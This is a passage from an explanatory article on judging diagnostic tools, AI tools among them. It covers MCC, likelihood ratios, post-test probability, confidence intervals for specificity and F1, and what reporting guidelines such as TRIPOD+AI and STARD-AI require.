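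At a prevalence of 1%, a tool with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.9% to reach an MCC of 0.9. A low MCC for a screening tool may therefore reflect the rarity of the disease more than the quality of the tool.

Chicco and colleagues accept that MCC's dependence on prevalence makes it unsuitable for comparing results from different datasets. In their example, one tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.70 and an MCC of 0.4 in a study with 50% prevalence. A better tool, with 0.80 for both measures, has an MCC of 0.3 in a study with 5% prevalence. They recommend Youden's index for such comparisons. They also suggest ignoring MCC when researchers have set the prevalence themselves by choosing how many healthy volunteers to recruit, which is common in diagnostic research.

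An MCC of 0.56 also has no simple meaning for a doctor or patient, and Van Calster and colleagues call the measure hard to interpret. They advise against using MCC or balanced accuracy at clinical thresholds because neither is proper. When they corrected the probabilities of the ADNEX model, MCC fell from 0.63 to 0.48 and balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70, while net benefit hardly changed.

At a given prevalence, MCC is proportional to the difference a tool would measure between two groups divided by the random variation in that difference, so it is a good guide to which tool is more likely to detect a small difference in prevalence. For Collot and colleagues' first pair of programs, MCC is 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B, and for the second pair it is 0.35 for A and 0.41 for B. Both results agree with the earlier calculations. Collot and colleagues did not include MCC in their simulation.

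*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes MCC as the standard measure for yes-or-no classification. However, MCC describes a tool at one threshold, which somebody still has to choose, and it doesn't measure how harmful each mistake is. Assel and Vickers's four cancer tests show the consequence at a prevalence of 20%.

| Test (sensitivity / specificity) | Balanced accuracy | MCC | F1 | Net benefit at 10% |
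|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 90% | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.111 |
| 90% / 60% | 0.750 | 0.400 | 0.514 | 0.144 |
| 95% / 50% | 0.725 | 0.366 | 0.481 | 0.146 |
| 99% / 47% | 0.730 | 0.379 | 0.482 | 0.151 |

MCC ranks the four tests in the same order as F1, with the least useful test first. Balanced accuracy ranks that test joint first and the most useful test third. In this example, including true negatives does not correct the ranking because the doctors consider a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and neither measure lets them set that weight.

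## What do likelihood ratios tell a clinician that F1 cannot?

Likelihood ratios let a clinician work out how likely a particular patient is to have a condition, given the test result. F1 describes a tool's performance across a whole test group and cannot be converted into one patient's risk. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define the likelihood ratio of a result, in effect, as the share of ill people who get that result divided by the share of healthy people who get it. A tool that answers yes or no has two ratios:

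Positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

In the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the positive ratio is 0.80 / 0.10, or 8, and the negative ratio is 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.22. A positive result is eight times as common in ill people as in healthy people, and a negative result is less than a quarter as common. A ratio of 1 means the result provides no information. F1 is 0.80 in both Clinic A and Clinic C, but the useless tool in Clinic A has positive and negative ratios of 1, while the ratios in Clinic C are 76 and 0.20.

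### From pre-test to post-test probability

The pre-test probability is the patient's risk before the test result, and the post-test probability is the risk after it. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it:

Post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The counts in the running example show why this works. Before the test, 100 people are ill and 900 are healthy, so the odds of illness are 100 / 900, or 0.111. The tool flags 80% of the ill people and 10% of the healthy ones, so 80 ill and 90 healthy people are flagged. The odds among them are 80 / 90, or 0.889, eight times as high. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of illness, here 47%. For a negative result, multiplying 0.111 by the negative likelihood ratio of 0.222 gives odds of 0.025 and a probability of 2.4%.

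The same two ratios serve patients who start at other risks, as long as the tool is equally accurate for them.

| Risk before the test | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% |

The study's precision of 47% applies only to the patient in the middle row. If a doctor would order a biopsy at a risk of 10%, the test is pointless for the patient whose risk beforehand is 1%, because even a positive result leaves the risk below 10%. For the patient who starts at 30%, a negative result lowers the risk to just under 10% and could spare the patient a biopsy.

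A doctor can also divide the odds at the threshold by the patient's pre-test odds to find the likelihood ratio a result needs to reach the threshold. For the patient with a 1% pre-test probability, that is 0.111 / 0.0101, or 11, but this tool's ratio is only 8.

Clinicians can be far off when they estimate the effect of a test result without calculating it. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) found that practitioners' estimates for a positive exercise stress test for heart disease implied a median likelihood ratio of 21, while the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. For a patient with a 10% risk before the test, a ratio of 21 raises the risk to 70%, while the evidence-based ratios raise it to about 20%. For urine cultures, the median implied ratio matched the evidence, at 9.

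### Confirming disease and ruling it out

Two of Assel and Vickers's cancer tests have the same balanced accuracy, 0.75, but very different likelihood ratios. The table assumes a patient with a 20% risk.

| Test (sensitivity / specificity) | Positive ratio | Negative ratio | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 90% | 6.00 | 0.44 | 60% | 10% |
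| 90% / 60% | 2.25 | 0.17 | 36% | 4% |

The 60/90 test is better at confirming cancer, and the 90/60 test is better at ruling it out. If the next step were a dangerous operation that a surgeon would perform only when the risk of cancer was above 50%, only the 60/90 test could change the decision.

A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk has the opposite problem. A patient at 20% is already above that threshold, so only a negative result with a likelihood ratio below 0.44 can change the plan. The 60/90 test's negative ratio is 0.44, which puts the patient exactly at the threshold, where a biopsy and no biopsy seem equally good. This is why the test's net benefit was the same as that of biopsying everybody. A negative result on the 90/60 test lowers the risk to 4%, so the doctor can skip the biopsy.

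### Ratios for ranges of a score

Many AI tools produce a score, and a single cut-off treats a patient just above it like a patient far above it. Deeks and Altman warn that reducing results with several categories to two may discard useful information. In *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019) use an invented blood sugar test for diabetes as an example. At a cut-off of 98 mg/dL, its sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity 0.95, so the positive ratio is 12 and the negative ratio 0.42. They also calculate ratios for particular blood sugar values, which avoids relying on a single cut-off.

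| Result | Likelihood ratio | Risk for a patient who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (98 or above) | 12.0 | 57% |
| Exactly 98 | 2.68 | 23% |
| Between 93 and 98 | 1.17 | 11% |
| Negative (below 98) | 0.42 | 4% |

A patient with a reading of exactly 98 counts as positive, but their risk of diabetes is 23%, not 57%. Patients with readings between 93 and 98 count as negative, but as a group their risk is slightly higher than it was before the test.

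Each ratio is a slope on the ROC curve, because the curve plots the share of ill people who test positive against the share of healthy people who test positive. The positive ratio is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner to the point for the cut-off, and the negative ratio is the slope of the line from that point to the top right corner. The ratio for a range of scores is the slope of the line between the points at the ends of the range, and the ratio for an exact score is the slope of the curve at that point. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh report that researchers have long confused the ratio for an exact score with the positive ratio, which in the diabetes example would give 2.68 instead of 12. They add that the ratio for an exact score is very hard to estimate without a large database, so ranges are more practical.

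The same problem arises in genetics with software that predicts whether a gene variant causes disease. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (2022) rejects using a single likelihood ratio for all scores above a cut-off, because that ratio is correct only on average and is probably wrong for variants with extreme scores.

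#### An AI blood test for infection

Liesenfeld, Arora and colleagues tested TriVerity in *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis* (2025). TriVerity measures the activity of 29 immune genes in a blood sample and uses machine learning to produce separate scores for bacterial infection, viral infection and severe illness, each with five bands. The table covers the bacterial score in 729 emergency patients whose infection status was clear to doctors who later reviewed their records. The last column is calculated from the ratios.

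| Band | Bacterial infection | No bacterial infection | Likelihood ratio | Risk in the study | Risk for a patient who starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 165 | 12 | 8.04 | 93% | 78% |
| High | 107 | 25 | 2.50 | 81% | 52% |
| Moderate | 90 | 46 | 1.14 | 66% | 33% |
| Low | 85 | 92 | 0.54 | 48% | 19% |
| Very Low | 13 | 94 | 0.08 | 12% | 3% |

To calculate F1, an evaluator would have to choose one cut-off and merge the bands on each side of it.

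| Bands that count as positive | F1 | Positive ratio | Negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 0.52 | 8.04 | 0.67 |
| High and above | 0.71 | 4.30 | 0.47 |
| Moderate and above | 0.80 | 2.55 | 0.31 |
| Low and above | 0.83 | 1.49 | 0.08 |

The lowest cut-off has the highest F1 score, 0.83, but a positive result there raises the odds of a bacterial infection by only about half. That cut-off is good for ruling infection out, but a clinician cannot tell this from the F1 score. Flagging every patient would score not much lower, at 0.77, because 63% of them had a bacterial infection.

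Liesenfeld and colleagues compare the results with a survey of 153 American clinicians, who on average would prescribe antibiotics at a 69% probability of infection. Based on the likelihood ratios, a Very High result raises a patient's probability past 69% if it starts at 22% or more, and a High result does so if it starts at 47% or more. The average patient in the study started at 63%, already below the threshold, so a Low result would not change the decision. The threshold varied from 55% for severely ill patients to 84% for those with mild illness.

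The manufacturer suggests reading both Low and Very Low as "rule-out", which is too generous for the Low band, where 85 of 177 patients had a bacterial infection. The study probably overstates how well the test works in everyday use, because the main analysis left out patients whose infection status remained uncertain. With all 1,222 patients included, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer, and nobody has yet shown that using the test improves patients' health.

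### Rules of thumb

*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* lists the usual guidelines for interpreting likelihood ratios. A ratio above 10 or below 0.1 makes a "large and often conclusive" difference. Ratios of 5 to 10 or 0.1 to 0.2 make a moderate difference, and ratios of 2 to 5 or 0.2 to 0.5 make a small one. Ratios closer to 1 make hardly any difference.

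These labels don't account for the patient's risk before the test. A ratio of 10 raises a risk from 0.5% to only 4.8%, which is far from conclusive, while a "small" ratio of 3 raises a risk from 30% to 56%. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* cautions that the interpretation of ratios depends very much on the clinical context. The 90/60 test's ratios, for example, count as small and moderate, but a negative result can still spare a patient a biopsy.

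Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026), in *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, examine an AI tool that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in heart tracings that appear normal. Its positive likelihood ratio is 3.85 and its negative likelihood ratio is 0.26. Among 50-year-olds, about 0.5% of whom have the condition, the risk is 1.9% after a positive result and 0.13% after a negative one. In the original study population, where 8.4% had it, the risks are 26% and about 2%. They conclude that the tool is much better at excluding the condition than at confirming it. For the 50-year-olds, though, a negative result adds little reassurance, because about 99.5% of them do not have the condition anyway.

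### The diagnostic odds ratio

The diagnostic odds ratio is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one, or equivalently (TP × TN) / (FP × FN). In the running example it is 8 / 0.222, or 36. Because it combines the two ratios into one number, it does not show which of them is good. For example, the 60/90 and 90/60 cancer tests both have a diagnostic odds ratio of 13.5.

*Application of artificial intelligence in non-invasive cardiovascular imaging for coronary artery disease* pooled eight studies of software that detects narrowed heart arteries, and *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions* pooled results for tools that look for skin cancer. The diagnostic odds ratios from these two published reviews of AI tools are close to that of the running example. The last two columns assume a patient with a 10% risk.

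| Tool | Diagnostic odds ratio | Positive ratio | Negative ratio | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 36.0 | 8.00 | 0.22 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Skin lesions | 36.9 | 5.02 | 0.14 | 36% | 1.5% |
| Coronary arteries | 32.5 | 2.98 | 0.09 | 25% | 1.0% |

A positive result means a disease risk of nearly one in two with the first tool and one in four with the last, but the last tool is the best at ruling disease out. *The Toolbox for Rating Diagnostic Tests* (Zasada, Guzik and colleagues, 2025) includes F1 and the diagnostic odds ratio in its table of the main measures, but neither likelihood ratio. An evaluator who follows that table could miss the difference between these tools.

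The diagnostic odds ratio is also hard to estimate precisely. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026) compared AI tools and human readers at spotting blocked brain arteries on CT scans. Tools that combined scans with clinical information had a diagnostic odds ratio of 75, with a plausible range of 16 to 236. The researchers treat their comparisons of these ratios as exploratory, not as a clinical ranking.

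### Uncertain and infinite ratios

A likelihood ratio can depend on very few patients. *Validation of a risk prediction model for COVID-19* tested a points score that predicts severe illness. One of the 75 patients who became severely ill had a score in the low range, compared with 105 of the 280 others. The likelihood ratio for a low score is 0.036, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.005 to 0.251. For a patient at the study's average risk of 21%, a low score means a risk of about 0.9%, but the risk could be as high as 6%. If two of the severely ill patients had scored low instead of one, the ratio would have doubled.

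Pooling studies narrows the range of plausible likelihood ratios. For AI tools that look for the parasite *Schistosoma haematobium* in urine samples, *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium* found a positive likelihood ratio of 7.6, with an interval of 5.0 to 11.6. A positive result would then raise a 20% risk of infection to between 56% and 74%.

When no healthy person tests positive, specificity is 100% and the positive likelihood ratio is infinite. Taken literally, an infinite ratio means that a positive result proves a patient has the disease, however unlikely it was beforehand. But if none of 50 healthy people test positive, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a test with 60% sensitivity would have a ratio of only 10. *Early sepsis recognition*, a small pilot study of TriVerity, found 100% specificity for ruling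 in viral infection. In the larger study, 8 of 552 patients without a viral infection scored Very High, and the ratio was 41.

Baygin and colleagues list the other problem cases. The positive likelihood ratio is undefined if nobody in either group tests positive, and the diagnostic odds ratio is infinite if a useful test produces no false positives or no false negatives. A negative likelihood ratio of 0, from a study in which the test missed no cases, deserves the same suspicion as an infinite positive likelihood ratio.

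### Combining results

A doctor can combine two test results by multiplying the patient's odds of disease by both likelihood ratios, but only if the tests are independent among ill people and also among healthy people. If the test in the running example were repeated and came back positive both times, this method would multiply the odds by 8 × 8, or 64, and raise a risk of 10% to 88%. But if the second run always reproduces the first, it adds no information, and the true risk is still 47%, as it was after the first positive.

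Liesenfeld and colleagues avoided the assumption by measuring risk directly in patients grouped by both qSOFA, a bedside score of breathing, blood pressure and alertness, and TriVerity's severity band. Among patients with a low qSOFA score, 7.7% needed intensive treatment within a week. Multiplying their odds by the Very High band's likelihood ratio of 11.3 predicts a risk of 49%, and the measured risk was 52%. The agreement is encouraging, but only 31 of the 1,120 patients were in that band.

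Independence is less plausible when an AI tool uses the same information as the doctor. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool with up to 22 inputs, including temperature, heart rate and the blood marker procalcitonin. Its four risk categories have likelihood ratios from 0.15 to 9.76. In the study, 35% of patients had sepsis, as did 84% of those in the highest category. Suppose a doctor starts at 35%, triples the odds because of a high procalcitonin level, which gives 62%, and then multiplies the odds by 9.76 because the tool puts the patient in the highest category. The result is 94%, but the doctor has counted procalcitonin twice. The same error occurs if the doctor's starting estimate already takes the patient's fever into account.

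### Why the ratios do not rank tests

A change in prevalence alone does not alter a likelihood ratio, but a change in the mix of patients can alter it, as happened with the exercise test for coronary disease described earlier. The AUROC of the sepsis tool that Watson and colleagues tested ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across seven hospitals, so its likelihood ratios probably vary too.

Even accurate likelihood ratios do not show which test is more useful, because they leave out how many people get each result. The table shows the four cancer tests applied to 10,000 patients at a prevalence of 12.5%.

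| Test (sensitivity / specificity) | Positive ratio | Negative ratio | Diagnostic odds ratio | Biopsies avoided | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 90% | 6.00 | 0.44 | 13.5 | 8,375 | 500 |
| 90% / 60% | 2.25 | 0.17 | 13.5 | 5,375 | 125 |
| 95% / 50% | 1.90 | 0.10 | 19.0 | 4,438 | 63 |
| 99% / 47% | 1.87 | 0.02 | 87.8 | 4,125 | 13 |

For a doctor with a biopsy threshold of 10%, the 90/60 test has the highest net benefit, even though it has neither the highest positive likelihood ratio nor the lowest negative one, and its diagnostic odds ratio ties for last. After a negative result, the remaining risk of cancer is 0.3% with the 99/47 test and 2.3% with the 90/60 test. Both are well below 10%, so the doctor would not biopsy in either case. The 90/60 test spares more patients a biopsy, which for this doctor narrowly outweighs the extra cancers it misses, as calculated earlier.

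## What should an evaluation of a diagnostic tool report?

An evaluation should report the four counts of the two-by-two table, the decision threshold used, and the prevalence both in the test group and where doctors will use the tool. Readers can calculate F1 and every other measure of yes-or-no results from the counts, but they cannot recover the counts from F1. If the tool produces probabilities, the evaluation should also show whether they are accurate. The main guidelines each cover part of this, and they disagree about F1.

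### What the guidelines cover

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model using either traditional statistics or machine learning. It replaces a 2015 checklist and requires papers to list every performance measure with a reason for using it, give the numbers of participants with and without the condition, and report results with confidence intervals.

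The TRIPOD+AI checklist mentions neither F1 nor specificity, because Collins and colleagues wanted to improve reporting, not to prescribe how to evaluate a model. A paper could therefore comply while reporting F1, if it gave a reason. Readers could still combine its participant numbers with precision and sensitivity to calculate specificity. The checklist's item on decision thresholds applies only to papers that develop a model, so a team testing someone else's model could omit the threshold and still comply with that item.

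*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that compare an AI tool's results with a reference standard. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues consulted more than 240 people and added 18 new or modified items to the 2015 STARD checklist. Of the reporting checklists, STARD-AI does the most to make true negatives visible, because it requires authors to cross-tabulate the tool's results against the reference standard. For a yes-or-no tool, this gives the two-by-two table.

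*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also has items on the cut-off, whether researchers fixed it in advance, and whether the condition is as common in the data as in the population where doctors will use the tool. Two more items cover the severity of disease in patients who have the condition and the other diagnoses in those who don't. Readers need both to judge the spectrum effect. But authors can submit the form with gaps. One research team left the lines for intended sample size and error analysis blank in its copy.

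Papers on large language models have their own checklist, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), which is due to be updated regularly. For tasks that assign a label, such as whether a patient has diabetes, authors must explain how they chose any threshold. The item on measures of output quality covers tasks such as summaries and translation, but not classification, and the item on results does not mention confidence intervals. The checklist would not have required Neves and colleagues, who used language models to look for 20 chronic conditions, to report specificity.

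The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, published *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* in 2007, years before F1 became common in medical papers. It is for companies submitting tests whose result is either positive or negative, and its appendices show how to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

Guidance on medical images has to cover a wider range of tasks. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), published in *Nature Methods* in 2024, has a fact sheet for each measure with its formula, the types of task it suits and whether it depends on prevalence. It recommends using one decision threshold for all measures, because choosing a separate threshold for each makes performance look better than it is. A companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), warns that F-scores are not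 comparable between datasets with different prevalences. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out that specificity and negative predictive value require true negatives, which evaluators cannot always define.

### Where the advice on F1 conflicts

Van Calster and colleagues consider four things essential: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the condition. They advise against F1, MCC and balanced accuracy. A report may also include sensitivity and specificity, or the two predictive values, but only as pairs and alongside the essential items.

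Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues (2025) give almost the opposite advice in their review, *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*. They recommend AUPRC, F1 and MCC for data in which one group is much larger than the other. An author who reported only AUPRC and F1 would be using two of the recommended measures but giving no figure that counts true negatives. The review does, however, recommend both predictive values for screening and triage.

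| Guidance | F1 | Specificity | Predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (Collins and colleagues) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| STARD-AI (Sounderajah and colleagues) | Not mentioned | Available from the cross-tabulation | Available from the cross-tabulation |
| TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant and colleagues) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Van Calster and colleagues | Inadvisable | Optional, with sensitivity | Optional, both together |
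| Kocak and colleagues | Useful at a chosen threshold | Defined, but absent from the recommendations | Useful for screening and triage |

Part of the disagreement arises because evaluations have different purposes. During development, a team may compare dozens of versions of its software on one test set, before anyone has decided what a doctor would do with the result. Prevalence is the same for every version, and a wrong ranking wastes the team's time but does not harm a patient. Kocak and colleagues also cover tasks such as marking lesions, where F1 is a sensible choice, whereas Van Calster and colleagues discuss only models that support decisions about patients.

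Purpose doesn't explain all of it, however, because Van Calster and colleagues also favour other measures for comparing models, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), so lower is better. When they corrected the ADNEX model's probabilities, its F1 fell but its Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118. For software that labels patients, this is a good reason to avoid F1 even during development.

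Experts also disagree about AUROC. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, object that it treats all thresholds as equally relevant. They would choose models by net benefit or partial AUROC within the range of thresholds that doctors would use. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the whole AUROC, but both groups recommend net benefit. Jurman, who with Chicco had earlier recommended MCC for all fields, has since co-written an editorial that lists MCC among the measures that shift with prevalence.

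### What papers leave out

Cabitza and colleagues write that papers usually report performance as single numbers, often to two or three decimal places, with no confidence interval, and that many authors use an arbitrary threshold of 0.5. Their editorial gives no counts to support this. Collins and colleagues cite systematic reviews that found key details missing from studies of prediction models. Van Calster and colleagues note that authors report AUROC and similar measures more often than calibration.

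Two reviews described earlier counted missing specificities in studies of health databases and missing thresholds on ROC curves, but neither was limited to AI tools.

### How certain is a specificity?

Specificity is calculated only from the healthy people tested, so its reliability depends on how many of them there were, not on the size of the whole study. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

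The simplest formula takes the observed share and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For a tool that clears 18 of 20 healthy people, it gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula avoids this problem. With p as the observed share, n as the number of healthy people and z = 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

The table applies it to three studies that all found a specificity of 90%. The last column shows the precision each interval implies for a tool with a sensitivity of 80% at a prevalence of 10%.

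| Healthy people cleared | 95% interval for specificity | Precision at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 69.9% to 97.2% | 23% to 76% |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 34% to 62% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 43% to 52% |

The result from 20 people is weak evidence. A tool that wrongly flags 30% of healthy people would still clear at least 18 out of 20 in about one of every 28 such studies. If the tool clears 900 out of 1,000, a buyer can be fairly sure that it wrongly flags between 8% and 12% of healthy people like those in the study. Van Calster and colleagues report that early recommendations called for at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller group, and that researchers can now calculate the number a particular study needs.

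A good report lets readers see how many healthy people the study included. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes accurate reporting of health research, reproduces a model sentence in *Estimates of accuracy* from a study of MRI scans for pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs). In that study, 46 patients had the disease, sensitivity was 89%, specificity 91%, precision 93% and negative predictive value 86%.

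Those figures fit a table of 41 true positives, 5 false negatives, 3 false positives and 30 true negatives. Only 33 patients had no scarring, so the published interval for specificity is wide, from 76% to 98%. The precision of 93% comes from a group in which 58% of patients had scarring. At a prevalence of 10%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be about 52%.

#### Several images from one patient

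The formula assumes that each result comes from a different person. Suppose the 1,000 healthy results in the table were images from 20 patients, 50 from each. If the tool gave the same answer for every image of a patient, then 900 correct results would mean 18 patients classified correctly, and the right interval would be the one in the top row.

Real data usually fall between these extremes. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, add up each patient's results and measure how much the totals vary between patients. In their simulations, intervals that ignored the grouping were too narrow, while their own contained the true value about as often as they should. The method relies on having many patients, so it is less suited to a study with only 20. It also breaks down when a measure is exactly 0% or 100%.

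### An interval for F1

Uncertainty is harder to estimate for F1 than for specificity because F1 isn't a proportion of a fixed group. Hong and colleagues use the delta method, which calculates how much F1 changes when each cell of the confusion matrix changes slightly and combines this with the random variation in the cells.

For a yes-or-no tool, an evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for F1 using the threat score from the tornado debate. The threat score is a simple proportion, so the evaluator can apply Wilson's formula to it and convert both limits with F1 = 2 × threat score / (1 + threat score).

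In the running example, with 80 true positives, 90 false positives and 20 false negatives, the threat score is 80 / 190, or 0.42, with an interval of 0.353 to 0.492. These convert to an F1 of 0.59 with an interval of 0.52 to 0.66. The delta method gives the same limits to two decimals. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from their 894 women and recalculated F1 each time. Their interval was 0.79 to 0.84, and the shortcut gives the same result.

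The shortcut assumes one result per patient and a sample in which the number of ill people is left to chance, so it does not suit a study that recruits fixed numbers of ill and healthy people. The interval also reflects only sampling variation and does not account for using the tool in another population. The same tool's F1 would be far outside the interval at a prevalence of 5% or 50%.

### Rewriting "an F1 of 0.80"

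Suppose a paper states that "the tool detects the condition with an F1 of 0.80", and the tool's makers want family doctors to use it to decide whom to refer to a specialist. The test set has 1,000 patients, and 40% of them have the condition because the researchers included extra cases. Among the patients whom family doctors would test, about 10% have it. A more useful report would read as follows.

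> Researchers tested the tool on 1,000 patients, using a decision threshold they had fixed beforehand on other patients. The tool flagged 360 of the 400 patients who had the condition and 140 of the 600 who did not, so its sensitivity was 90.0% (95% interval 86.7% to 92.6%) and its specificity was 76.7% (73.1% to 79.9%). About 10% of the patients whom family doctors would test have the condition. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in those patients, the tool would flag 300 of every 1,000, of whom 90 would have the condition, and it would miss 10 cases. Its precision would be 30% and its negative predictive value 98.6%. For doctors who refer patients at a risk of 10% or more, the tool's net benefit would be 0.067, compared with 0 for referring everybody or nobody. For doctors who refer at 5% or more, it would be 0.079, compared with 0.053 for referring everybody.

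The F1 of 0.80 is correct for the test set, where precision is 360 / 500, or 72%. Among the family doctors' patients it would be 0.45. The report gives precision at the lower prevalence because that is the figure a doctor there needs. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* provides the formulas:

Precision = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

Negative predictive value = Sp × (1 − p) / (Sp × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p)

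Here p is the intended prevalence, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. This gives a precision of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.21), or 30%. Precision would be 26% if sensitivity and specificity were both at the lower ends of their intervals, and 34% if both were at the upper ends. Cabitza and colleagues suggest repeating such calculations over a range of plausible prevalences, which would be sensible if the 10% were uncertain.

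The net benefit at a threshold of 10% is 0.09 − 0.21 × 1/9, or 0.067. The report gives no confidence interval for net benefit because Van Calster and colleagues exempt measures of clinical usefulness, for which experts still dispute the value of such intervals. Doctors who would refer patients only at a risk above 30% gain nothing from the tool, because a positive result raises the average patient's risk to only 30%.

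If the tool produces a probability, the report should add AUROC, a calibration plot and the distribution of predicted risks in ill and healthy people. Readers cannot calculate these from the table because they require every patient's probability. The calibration plot should come from patients like those the family doctors see, because a tool that is well calibrated in a group where 40% are ill will usually overstate the risk in a group where only 10% are.
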